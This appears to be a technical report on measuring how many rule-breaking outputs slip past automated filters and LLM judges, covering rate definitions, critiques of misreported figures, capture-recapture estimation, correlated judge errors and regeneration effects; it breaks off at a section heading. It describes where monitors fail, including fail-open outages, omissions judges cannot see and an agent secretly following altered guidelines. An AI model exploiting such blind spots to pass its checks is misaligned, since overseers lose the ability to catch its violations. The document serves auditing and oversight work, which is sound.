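# Residual violation rates after automated filtering: estimating what LLM judges let through

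## What automated filtering leaves behind, and the rates that describe it

Automated output filtering checks each text that an AI system generates before a user sees it. The check may be a list of banned words, a small classifier trained to recognise hate speech, or a large language model (LLM) that reads the text alongside a written rule and judges whether the text breaks it. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge. The check or set of checks that determines whether a text goes out is called a gate, and a text generated but not yet shown to anyone is called a candidate output, or candidate.

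A gate can hold back a text that follows the rule or pass one that breaks it. The second error is hard to detect from inside the system because the log entry for a bad text that passed looks exactly like the entry for a good one. Somebody has to read released texts to find these errors. For an audit, a violation is therefore an output that breaks the written rule according to a human reference standard, regardless of the gate's decision. That standard is the label human reviewers reach when they apply the rule under a fixed procedure.

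An automated filter can miss as many violations as the instances it removes. *Dual Optimal* (2026) describes a dataset for training chat models, from which two stages of filtering discarded 8.8% of the instances. A graduate student then audited a random sample of the accepted instances for three types of hallucination, or invented content, and found them at rates of 2.4%, 3.5% and 4.9%. Because one instance can contain more than one type, the sum of these rates is an upper bound, so at most 10.8% of the accepted instances contained a hallucination. This residual rate could not have been estimated, even roughly, from the discard rate alone.

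### From candidate to released output

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical path through a commercial gate. The service first evaluates the user's prompt. If the prompt passes, the model writes a response and the service evaluates that too. A response that passes goes back to the application unchanged. Otherwise, the service replaces it with the operator's preconfigured message or masks the sensitive details in it.

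Other systems try again after rejecting a draft. *Finbot* (2026) presents a demonstration assistant that answers customers' questions about payments. In one scenario, both drafts of an answer include an invented fee, so the gate rejects them. It then checks a fallback built from the payment records, which states the expected date, and the customer receives that text instead. "Released output" therefore covers whatever the user receives, including regenerated and fallback texts. An audit that samples only first drafts will miss part of what users read.

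Sometimes an error or a timeout prevents the gate from returning a valid verdict. The consequences of such a gate malfunction depend on how the operator has configured the system. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filter on its Azure OpenAI service, warns that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The only sign is an error message in the object that holds the filter results. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting applications, lets customers choose what happens when a call to Amazon's guardrails fails or times out. The default is to reject the request, but a "fail open" option lets the traffic proceed unmoderated. If a gate that fails open times out on 1% of 100,000 candidates, 1,000 texts go out unchecked. Malfunctions need their own count, because counting them as "passed" when the gate fails open,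 or as "rejected" when it fails closed, records verdicts the gate never gave.

### Verdict against human label

Suppose a system generates 100,000 candidates, 2,000 (2%) of which are violations. Its gate rejects 80% of the violations and passes 97% of the acceptable texts. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the gate never malfunctions and that the operator drops every rejected candidate, so the released outputs are exactly the candidates that passed. If human reviewers could label all 100,000 candidates, they would get this table.

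| | Human label: violation | Human label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate rejects | 1,600 | 2,940 | 4,540 |
| Gate passes | 400 | 95,060 | 95,460 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

In standard statistical terms, with "violation" as the positive class, the 1,600 are true positives, the 2,940 false positives, the 400 false negatives and the 95,060 true negatives. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use more concrete names for the same four outcomes in *Accepted but Wrong*, their study of release gates for LLM-repaired code: safe non-release, false rejection, false acceptance and correct completion. They warn that their abbreviation FA always means "false acceptance" (a false negative), never "false alarm" (a false positive).

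Each of the usual rates is one cell or total of this table divided by another. Names vary between fields and different rates often share a numerator, so the safest way to identify a rate is by its denominator.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | violations | all candidates | 2,000 / 100,000 = 2% |
| Gate failure rate | rejected candidates | all candidates | 4,540 / 100,000 = 4.54% |
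| Sensitivity | rejected violations | all violations | 1,600 / 2,000 = 80% |
| Miss rate | passed violations | all violations | 400 / 2,000 = 20% |
| Specificity | passed acceptable texts | all acceptable texts | 95,060 / 98,000 = 97% |
| False rejection rate | rejected acceptable texts | all acceptable texts | 2,940 / 98,000 = 3% |
| Residual violation rate | released violations | all released outputs | 400 / 95,460 = 0.42% |

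The miss rate and the residual violation rate have the same numerator, the 400 violations that got through, but they differ almost fifty-fold. The miss rate describes the gate, as the probability that it passes a violation, while the residual violation rate describes what users receive, as the probability that a released text is a violation. *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* (Emmert‐Streib, Moutari and Dehmer, 2019) calls the first the false negative rate and the second the false omission rate. Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence call the second quantity elusion, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed part of the collection.

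"Gate failure rate" is the term most likely to mislead. It is the share of candidates that fail the gate, whether they are rejected rightly or wrongly. Some writers instead use "gate failure" for the gate's own misses. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on release checks for LLM applications, comes close to that usage when it refers to near-zero tolerance for "guardrail failures", meaning lapses of the guardrail itself. Under the first definition, a gate failure rate of 4.54% means that the gate rejected 4.54% of candidates, which doesn't show how well the gate works.

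The denominator of the gate failure rate can also change from check to check when the gate is a chain of several checks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports activation rates for a series of scoring gates, the highest about 25%, and states that each rate covers only the instances that reached that stage. A reader who missed this would mistake a quarter of a later, smaller pool for a quarter of everything generated. If a first check rejects 3% of all candidates and a second rejects 2% of those that remain, the gate failure rate of the whole chain is 4.94%, slightly less than the sum of the two rates.

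### Two gates with the same rejection count

A different gate could also reject 4,540 of the same 100,000 candidates, 2,000 of which are violations, but have a sensitivity of only 0.40. It would stop 800 violations and pass 1,200. The other 3,740 texts it rejected would be acceptable.

| | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates rejected | 4,540 | 4,540 |
| Gate failure rate | 4.54% | 4.54% |
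| Violations among the rejected | 1,600 | 800 |
| Acceptable texts among the rejected | 2,940 | 3,740 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |
| Violations released | 400 | 1,200 |
| Residual violation rate | 0.42% | 1.26% |

These two gates look identical on a dashboard that tracks only rejections, but users of the second receive three times as many violations. The same rejection count is compatible with an even wider range of residual rates. A gate that rejected 4,540 candidates and caught every violation would leave a residual rate of zero. One that rejected 4,540 acceptable texts and nothing else would leave 2,000 violations among 95,460 releases, or 2.10%. A gate that rejected 4,540 candidates at random would leave a rate of about 2%, since random removal does not, on average, change the proportion of violations.

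Reading what a gate rejects takes less work than hunting for rare violations among 95,460 releases, but it does not show how many violations the gate missed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports an audit of the rejections made by five rule-based gates on an agent that acts through software tools. It counts a rejected action as a true block if the reference solution also avoids that action, and as a false block if the reference solution performs it. One gate made only true blocks, and another had such poor precision (the share of its rejections that were right) that the paper marks it for revision. These results concern only the top row of the table. In the running example, the first gate's precision is 35% and the second's is 18%, but neither gate's miss rate can be calculated from its precision alone. A gate that stops 800 of the 2,000 violations has a miss rate of 60%. If the candidates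 had contained only 1,000 violations, the same rejections would give a miss rate of 20%.

A judge can have low precision and still miss few violations if it flags most instances. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on auditing whether AI agents comply with policies, compares an LLM judge with the consensus of two human annotators on 207 instances. The judge flagged 159 of them, and 121 of those flags (76%) were wrong, but it missed only 4 of the 42 violations (9.5%).

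### How the rates are connected

A short derivation links the residual violation rate to the other quantities. Write N for the number of candidates, p for the prevalence, m for the miss rate and g for the gate failure rate. There are N × p violations among the candidates, and the gate passes a share m of them, so N × p × m violations go out. The gate passes N × (1 − g) candidates altogether. Dividing the first number by the second removes N:

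**residual violation rate = prevalence × miss rate / (1 − gate failure rate)**

This gives 0.02 × 0.20 / 0.9546 = 0.0042 for the first gate and 0.02 × 0.60 / 0.9546 = 0.0126 for the second, matching the tables.

The gate failure rate has little effect on the residual rate. As long as a gate rejects only a few percent of candidates, the denominator stays close to 1 and the residual rate is roughly prevalence times miss rate. If the first gate rejected more acceptable texts, doubling its gate failure rate to 9.08%, but stopped the same violations, the residual rate would rise from 0.42% to 0.44% because the same 400 violations would be among fewer releases. The residual rate depends mainly on prevalence and miss rate, neither of which is in the gate's log.

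The residual rate depends directly on prevalence, so it can change even when the gate does not. Suppose users begin to ask harder questions and the share of violations among candidates rises from 2% to 4%. With sensitivity still at 0.80 and specificity still at 0.97, the gate now rejects 6,080 of 100,000 candidates and releases 93,920, of which 800 are violations. The residual rate is 0.85%, although the miss rate is still 20%. Habibzadeh (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, an article on errors in diagnostic tests, notes that predictive values depend strongly on how common the disease is. The same applies here because the residual violation rate is one minus the negative predictive value. A fall in the residual rate from one quarter to the next might therefore reflect a better gate, or a better generator in front of an unchanged gate.

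The reverse also occurs, when a gate misses a large share of violations but few get through because there were few to begin with. In one part of their study, Chen and colleagues had models write whole programs and checked them with a gate that ran each program on typical inputs and one edge case. Among wrong programs that ran without errors on the typical input, the gate released 11% of those by the open model qwen3.6 and 48% of those by the commercial model GPT-5.6-luna. But GPT-5.6-luna wrote wrong programs less often than qwen3.6, and only a few in total, so the miss rate alone would misleadingly make it look like the more dangerous of the two.

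The formula assumes that the released outputs are exactly the candidates that passed the filter on a single pass. Regeneration breaks that assumption, because the system writes a new text for each of the 4,540 rejected candidates and sends it through the first gate. If 2% of the new texts are violations, the residual rate stays at 0.42%. It seems more likely, though, that prompts that led to a rejection will produce violations at a higher rate. If a fifth of the new texts were violations, the gate would pass about 182 of them, and the residual rate over everything released would be 0.59%. If the system instead sends a fixed refusal message for each rejected candidate, the 4,540 harmless messages lower the rate to 0.40%, although the same number of violations reaches users. An audit of such a system should therefore state whether its denominator includes the refusal messages.

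### The wrong denominator in print

A third rate, besides the miss rate and the residual rate, expresses the 400 misses as a share of all 100,000 candidates, which gives 0.40%. Habibzadeh defines this quantity for medical tests and calls it the population false-negative rate. In Habibzadeh's example, a test with a sensitivity of 0.95 is given to 1,000 people, 200 of them ill, and misses 10. The population false-negative rate is 1%, and the ordinary false-negative rate is 5%. The population rate is fine to report under its full name. If it is labelled only "false negatives", most readers will take it for the miss rate, which is much larger where violations are rare.

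In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) built a benchmark for document retrieval and used an LLM judge to remove unsuitable facts and illogical questions. To validate the judge, eight researchers labelled 480 items by hand. The judge had passed 20 items that the researchers failed, which the paper reports as "only 4.2% false negatives overall". That percentage is a share of all 480 items, but two other rates can be calculated from the paper's table. Across both filtering stages, the researchers failed 150 items, so the judge missed 13.3% of the items it should have removed. The judge passed 240 items, so 8.3% of what it let through was bad.

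The 4.2% is also weak because Cho and Lee sampled evenly by verdict. Half of the 480 items were ones the judge had rejected, and a rejected item cannot be a miss. Adding more rejected items would have lowered the figure without any change in the judge. The 13.3% depends on the even split too. If the judge in ordinary use rejected one item in ten instead of one in two, and was right as often on passed items and on rejected items as it was in the sample, its miss rate would be about 58%. Only the 8.3% is unaffected by the split, since it is calculated from passed items alone. Cho and Lee do also report recall, another name for sensitivity, for each stage (89.6% and 83.6%), from which a careful reader can work out the miss rate in the sample.

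*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025), a study of how three chatbots respond to harmful requests in English and Hausa, makes the same slip and then words it in a way that is plainly wrong. The study used an LLM judge to label responses safe or unsafe. The judge did not block any responses, but the two-by-two table still applies. Two experts annotated 270 of the responses, and the judge matched the human labels on 234. Of the 36 mismatches, 26 were unsafe responses that the judge had called safe. The paper gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and explains that the "judge misses 1 in 10 violations". But the 9.6% is 26 divided by all 270 audited responses, when a rate of missed violations should be divided by the unsafe responses only.

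The paper does not report the number of violations, but it can be estimated closely. The remaining 10 mismatches were safe responses that the judge had called unsafe. Given the reported precision of 94.4%, the judge must have correctly flagged between 167 and 170 responses. The sample therefore held 193 to 196 violations, and the judge missed 26 of them, or about 13%. It called between 90 and 93 responses safe, so those 26 misses made up more than a quarter of its "safe" verdicts.

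| Misses as a share of | Running example, first gate | Cho and Lee | Said and Sani |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything checked | 0.40% | 4.2% (printed) | 9.6% (printed) |
| all violations (miss rate) | 20% | 13.3% | about 13% |
| all passed items | 0.42% | 8.3% | 28–29% |

The false positive rate that Said and Sani report has the same defect. They divide 10 false positives by all 270 responses, get 3.7%, and conclude that the judge is rarely too strict. As a share of the 74 to 77 responses that the humans considered safe, the rate is about 13%, the same as the miss rate. The judge was about as likely to err on a safe response as on an unsafe one. The reported figures make it look more lenient than strict because more than 70% of the responses in the sample were unsafe.

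Sensitivity and specificity trade places when the positive class changes. This section has treated a violation as the positive case, so sensitivity is the share of violations the judge catches. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a correct response as the positive case, which is natural when the judge is grading answers, so its sensitivity is what a gate's operator would call specificity. In one of its examples, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Someone who applied the 0.9 to a gate would expect it to miss 10% of violations, but a judge with those error rates would miss 30%.

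## Why an LLM judge cannot measure its own misses

The gate's log does not show how many violations passed, which is 400 in the running example. Storing the judge's confidence scores doesn't solve the problem. Among texts with a score of 0.02, one in fifty might be a violation, or one in five, and only someone who reads a sample of them can tell which.

Running the same judge again over the released texts mostly reproduces the first verdicts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran eight designs of a clinical-note judge three times each and got the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. The other 6.8% shows how unstable the verdicts are, not how often they are wrong, because a judge that misses every violation of a certain type will miss them again on each run.

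### A gate that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automated checks on a deployed ordering agent with a human reading of whole transcripts. The agent takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A driver program generated the test conversations in English or Mandarin, each with five to nine user turns. An analyst read the turns and tool calls and recorded a "pattern" when the same fault recurred across conversations.

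In one batch, the analyst found nine patterns, of which the automated checks had caught two (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). Pooled over all batches, the share caught was about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 defects.

These figures show that the checks missed a lot, but they are not miss rates as defined earlier. A pattern counts once however many conversations it affects, and one-off faults don't count at all. The paper lists the 0 out of 100 under recall, but it is a gate failure rate. Nobody measured specificity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their driver over-samples the complicated orders that the gate handles worst, so results on ordinary traffic would probably be better.

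The release gate failed none of the 220 conversations in one corpus because its verdict ignores the LLM judge's output. The judge scores each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and can add a note about a suspected bug, but the gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns nothing or breaks a hard-coded assertion. The judge wrote a suspected-bug note on 125 of the conversations, and 114 of those notes described a fault in the confirmation step or the cart. The rubric had no category for such faults, so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice".

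An operator could let the judge's notes block a release, but it is hard to say whether that would help without knowing the judge's specificity. Two annotators independently labelled 80 of the generated conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, a much smaller share than the 57% on which the judge wrote a note, so many of the notes may be false alarms. The formulas that correct a judge's reported rate for its known errors (covered in a later section) also don't work with the current gate, because its reported rate of zero leaves them nothing to correct.

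### Missing evidence, missing content and long conversations

An LLM judge can miss an error because its prompt lacks the evidence needed to detect it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of chatbot answers in which human annotators marked the errors. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. An LLM judge that received only the reply found nothing wrong in three runs. The same judge flagged the error when it also received the passages.

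Kumar and colleagues then compared three judges, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 claims with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Paying for a stronger judge did not make up for the missing document. The evidence from the RAGTruth answers is weaker. Giving one judge the source raised the share of marked errors it found from 65% to 91% when the errors it flagged were matched leniently to the annotators' marks, but stricter matching showed no gain.

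Missing evidence can lead a judge to reject correct text rather than miss errors. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the original article flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the incorrect sentences and 31% of the correct ones. A filter that rejected 80% of good text would be unusable, so its operator would probably loosen it, and it would then miss more of the incorrect sentences.

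Some rules require a text to include something, such as a fee or an allergy warning. Fox and colleagues tested whether judges detect when required content is missing. They took clinical notes that matched the transcript of a consultation, removed a known fact to make 293 damaged notes, and added or altered content to make another 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the damaged note below the intact one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

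A gate in use has no intact version to compare with, and the results for single notes were worse. The best design that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the perfect ones. Two yes-or-no designs caught 40% to 42% of the omissions but also flagged 32% of the perfect notes.

Fox and colleagues suggest that judges miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to examine. They propose listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking the note for each one. A pipeline built this way caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, so it still missed 63% of the notes with omissions. Both methods failed when the note restated the missing fact under another heading. All eight designs used one family of models with extended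 reasoning switched off. One design did better with a model from a second family, which did some reasoning. It caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, but still caught omissions less often than other errors.

A violation can also depend on how several turns relate. In one of the coffee conversations, a customer with dairy items in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that scores only the final reply for tone will miss the problem.

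Giving the judge the whole dialogue helps, but the results vary widely between models. *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 318 customer-service dialogues, averaging about 17 turns, in which the agent secretly followed altered versions of some guidelines. Depending on the industry, GPT-5 missed 16% to 22% of the violating turns, Gemini 3 Pro 5% to 9%, and the small model GPT-4o-mini 73% to 85%. These figures may overstate the miss rates in ordinary traffic, because the benchmark's search procedure kept alterations that a test judge had failed to detect.

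Yang and colleagues also read 256 of GPT-5's misses. In 70% of them, the judge had matched the turn to the wrong guideline, under which the agent's behaviour looked acceptable. It was also often too strict on compliant turns, enforcing requirements the guidelines did not contain. A high false rejection rate therefore does not guarantee a low miss rate.

### Estimating what two judges both missed

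The share of released outputs that a second judge flags can overstate the residual violation rate, because the judge also flags some acceptable texts. In the running example, suppose the second judge catches all 400 violations and wrongly flags 3% of the 95,060 acceptable texts. It would flag 3,252 texts, or 3.4% of releases, which is about eight times the true residual rate of 0.42%. Human reviewers can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged text, but they will still count only the violations that the second judge caught.

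Capture-recapture is a method for estimating what both judges missed. Ecologists use it to count animals they cannot see all at once. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later take a second catch. If half of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about half of the population. For violations, the equivalent formula is:

**estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both**

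For example, when the two annotators labelled 80 coffee conversations, one flagged 15, the other flagged 9, and 8 were on both lists. The estimated total is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations, one more than the 16 they found between them. With numbers this small, the estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the lists had shared 6 conversations instead of 8, the estimate would have been about 23.

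The method works on a gate only if the second judge reads the rejected candidates as well as the released ones. If it reads only the released ones, it cannot catch any violation that the gate also caught, so the formula divides by an overlap of zero. Reviewers must also confirm the flags from both judges so that false alarms are not counted as catches.

Suppose a second judge reads all 100,000 candidates in the running example and catches 1,200 of the 2,000 violations. The method assumes independence, meaning that the second judge is as likely to catch a violation the gate missed as one the gate caught. The second judge would then catch 960 of the 1,600 violations the gate caught, and the estimate would be 1,600 × 1,200 / 960 = 2,000, which is correct.

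Now suppose that 300 of the violations are omissions that neither judge can detect. If each judge still catches as many violations as before, and their catches are independent among the other 1,700, the overlap rises to about 1,129 and the estimate falls to 1,700. Because the estimate leaves out the 300 undetectable omissions, the gate seems to have missed 100 violations instead of 400.

Dependence can also make the estimated total too high. If one check looks for omissions and the other for invented facts, they will rarely catch the same text, and the small overlap will raise the estimate. However, the available measurements suggest that two general-purpose LLM judges share errors.

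### How often models make the same mistake

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking how the second sentence related to the first. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

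A standard formula converts this correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges with average correlation r, that number is k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 for this panel. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, as they did on 319 pairs, that answer was wrong about 9% of the time.

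Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous pairs, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. Ambiguity seems to explain only a small part of the effect, though. The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of pairs, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges, and differences in human disagreement accounted for no more than 14% of that gap.

The last column below applies a correlation of 0.39 to the misses in the running example. The column is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from a different task and covers all errors, not just misses.

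| | Independent misses | 300 violations that neither judge can detect | Misses correlated at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught by both judges | 960 | 1,129 | 1,113 |
| Estimated total (true value 2,000) | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,725 |
| Estimated gate misses (true value 400) | 400 | 100 | 125 |
| Estimated miss rate (true value 20%) | 20% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| Gate misses the second judge catches | 240 | 71 | 87 |

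In the correlated case, the second judge catches 60% of all violations but only 22% of those the gate missed. Its sensitivity on a general test set would therefore greatly overstate its value as an auditor.

Switching to a different kind of automated judge may not make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with two commercial "decision models" and found that their errors coincided too. For one of the decision models, this held on six of the seven sets of graded items. Possible causes include overly literal reading, unwritten scoring conventions, and disagreement among the human raters, but the data were not enough to separate them.

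A judge can also share errors with the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. A judge used as a filter lets these shared errors through.

### When the model auditor is stricter than the human

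Shared blind spots make a second judge miss violations, but model auditors sometimes report more violations than human auditors do. *Dual Optimal* supplemented the human audit described in the previous section with one by an LLM that had no other role in the project. The LLM found the three types of hallucination at rates of 5.6%, 7.4% and 8.8%, each about twice the human annotator's rate. These rates add up to an upper bound of 21.8%, compared with 10.8% from the human audit.

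The paper concludes that the model was over-sensitive and that the human rates are more reliable. That may be right, but the paper's only evidence is that the model's rate was higher on all nine criteria, which would also happen if the annotator had overlooked real faults. A second person could settle the question by reading the items that only the model flagged. The paper also gives no sample size for the audit, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for any of these rates.

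Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a clinician check their model auditor in *One note in three*, a study of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. They collected 565 notes from three commercial products. One model proposed possible errors, and a panel of two models then tried to refute each one. When the panel rejected a proposed error, that part of the note stood, so a wrong rejection is equivalent to a violation that a gate passes.

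A model then re-read 40 refusals that concerned possible omissions and judged 3 of them (7.5%) to be wrong. The model was also a member of the panel, so it was re-reading some of its own verdicts. A physician, who was also an author, read ten of the 40, including all three that the model had called wrong, without seeing the model's labels. The physician found none of them wrong, considering eight fair and abstaining on two.

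These samples are too small to yield a useful rate. If the 40 are treated as a simple random sample, 3 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 20%. The physician's ten were not a random sample, and eight of them showed only the relevant part of the note. The exercise does show that one clinician disagreed with the model on all three cases that made up its 7.5%.

Other checks in the scribe study suggest the opposite. The same physician and an independent clinician read 13 refusals, drawn from all error types, that the panel itself had rated as highly important, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. They may have been too ready to agree, since they accepted 45 of the 46 items they reviewed in those sessions, including errors that the panel had upheld. Still, the ten omissions are not enough to show that the panel rarely missed anything, or that a model auditor's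 count is always an upper bound.

The auditor's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. When Fox and colleagues told one model to refute a proposed error wherever it defensibly could, it upheld 9.3% of 1,295 proposals. When they told the same model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it upheld 79.0%. The residual rate measured by a model auditor can therefore be low or high on the same texts, depending on the prompt. A later section describes an audit of a tutoring system in which the judges also disagreed with human reviewers.

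### Using a second judge to direct human review

A second judge can still help human reviewers find misses. In the correlated example, suppose the second judge wrongly flags 3% of the acceptable releases. It would flag 2,939 released texts in total, and reviewers who read all of them would find 87 violations. That is 3.0% of the flagged texts, against 0.42% in a random sample of releases, so reviewers would find about seven times as many violations per hour of reading. They can use these violations to repair the gate. If reviewers confirm each violation, the count also gives a lower bound on the residual rate, here 0.09%.

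Triage is likely to work better if the second judge receives different inputs from the gate and checks the text in a different way. An operator could give the second judge the source documents, the whole conversation and a list of facts that the text must contain. Another model with the same prompt and inputs will probably repeat many of the gate's misses.

The second judge's flags can also divide the released outputs into groups, or strata, for a human audit. Reviewers read a random sample from each group, with a larger share from the flagged one, and weight the results by group size. A poor second judge makes this design less efficient but does not bias the estimate, which uses human labels from both groups. Reviewers cannot skip the unflagged group even though both judges passed everything in it, because in the example it contains 313 of the 400 missed violations among its 92,521 texts.

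## Choosing which released outputs to audit, and how many

Reviewers can estimate how many violations are among the 95,460 released texts in the running example by reading a few thousand of them, provided the sample is drawn at random from a complete list. Before drawing the sample, the auditor has to settle the rule, decide what counts as one output and build the list.

### The rule, the unit and the list

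Written rules often grade violations by severity. Microsoft grades each category of harm in its content filter on four levels, from safe to high. Under "hate", it rates a slur quoted in a research paper as low and a description of a group as inferior as medium. An auditor who counts everything rated low or above will report a higher residual rate than one who starts at medium. Severity also affects the sample size needed. If 40 of the 400 released violations were severe, a random sample of 3,000 texts would contain about 13 violations but probably only one severe one.

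The rule must not change during the audit. In *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery*, a guide for lawyers who search large document collections, Levine (2014) warns against using a sample labelled under one standard to estimate a rate under another. If reviewers tighten the rule halfway through, they have to relabel the texts they have already read.

The violation rate can be measured per message, per conversation or per user. Suppose the 95,460 texts, including the 400 violations, are replies in 19,092 conversations of five replies each. The rate per message is 0.42% however the violations are spread. The rate per conversation is 2.1% if each violation is in a different conversation, but only 0.5% if they come in groups of four. The rate per user also depends on the length of the audit period, because users receive more messages over a longer period and so have more chances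 to receive a violation. Reviewers may need the earlier turns to judge even a single message, as with the customer who mentioned a dairy allergy.

Removing duplicates changes the rate too. In one of Levine's examples, a collection holds 500,000 documents, 20% of them relevant. Deduplication removes 50,000 relevant documents and 350,000 irrelevant ones, so half of what remains is relevant. A chatbot may send the same refusal thousands of times, so an auditor who keeps only one copy of each text will measure a higher residual rate than users experience.

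The sampling list needs one row for every text a user received during the audit period. Each row should give the conversation, the release route, and the gate's verdict and score. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do office work, froze a list of 1,440 outputs before drawing 240 of them for human audit. The list included outputs with an automatic score of zero, even files the agent never delivered, because a judge's errors matter most there.

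A list of only the first drafts that passed the filter would omit released text that was corrected, rewritten, or substituted for a failed response. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university policy assistant that automatically corrects minor violations and rejects only major ones. The corrected text may still break the rule. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), a separate safety-tuned model rewrites rejected outputs. The assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) gives a cautious answer when its main process fails. It logs what triggered the fallback, separating timeouts and other infrastructure failures from policy failures, and an auditor could copy that log entry into the list.

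Users can also see part of a blocked reply. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an application can stream a reply in segments, and the service stops when it detects content it should filter. The user has already received the earlier segments, so a reply logged as filtered may still belong on the list of released outputs.

Texts released during a gate malfunction need their own label. The gate didn't check them, so they contain violations at the same rate as candidates, 2% in the example. If the gate fails open on 1% of candidates, those texts contain about 5% of all released violations.

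### Blocking, regenerating and fallback

The residual rate depends on what the system does after a rejection. Suppose all the violations in the running example come from hard prompts, which make up 5% of prompts and produce a violation in 40% of drafts. The judge still has a sensitivity of 0.80, but assume for simplicity that it never rejects an acceptable text. Of 100,000 first drafts, 2,000 are violations, and the judge rejects 1,600 of them.

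| After a rejection, the system | Violations released | Texts released | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| sends nothing (blocking) | 400 | 98,400 | 0.41% |
| sends a fixed refusal message | 400 | 100,000 | 0.40% |
| regenerates once, then blocks | 528 | 99,488 | 0.53% |
| regenerates until a draft passes | 588 | 100,000 | 0.59% |
| has another model rewrite the text until it passes (10% of rewrites violate) | 435 | 100,000 | 0.43% |
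| sends an unchecked fallback text (10% violate) | 560 | 100,000 | 0.56% |

Of every 100 drafts for hard prompts, 60 are acceptable and pass, 8 are violations that pass, and 32 are violations that the judge rejects. Violations therefore make up 8 of every 68 passing drafts, or 11.8%. If the system regenerates until a draft passes, all 5,000 hard prompts end in a released text, and 588 of those texts (11.8%) are violations. The judge still misses 20% of the violations it evaluates, but it evaluates more of them because the system replaces each rejected draft with a new one.

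According to *Odds Law* (2026), passing a check multiplies the odds that a text is acceptable by a fixed ratio, the pass rate of acceptable texts divided by the pass rate of violations. Here the ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the odds for hard prompts rise from 1.5 to 7.5, which again gives 11.8% violations. If every prompt carried the same 2% risk, the odds would rise from 49 to 245 and the residual rate would be 0.41% under either policy. Regenerating gives a higher rate than blocking only because some prompts are riskier than others, and blocking removes many of the risky ones.

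Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in code generation. They had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then used a more thorough set to find wrong programs that had passed. They call these false positives, which are misses in this report's terms. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks passed within a few tries and the hard ones remained.

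Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model of the process with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of drafts correct, and the rest are hard, with 13% correct. The tests pass all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. By this calculation, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 28% if the language model retries until every task has a passing program. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain why.

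The figure of 588 assumes that a new draft for a hard prompt is as risky as the first. A system that gives the rewriting model feedback on what was wrong, as RAIL Guard does, may do better. The 10% in the table is only an illustration. A limit on retries also helps. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails for an agent's actions that allow a set number of retries, then block the action and alert a human. An auditor should record how many attempts each text took, because in a system that regenerates until a draft passes, an audit of first drafts alone would find a rate of 0.41% when the rate in what users receive is 0.59%.

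### Drawing the sample

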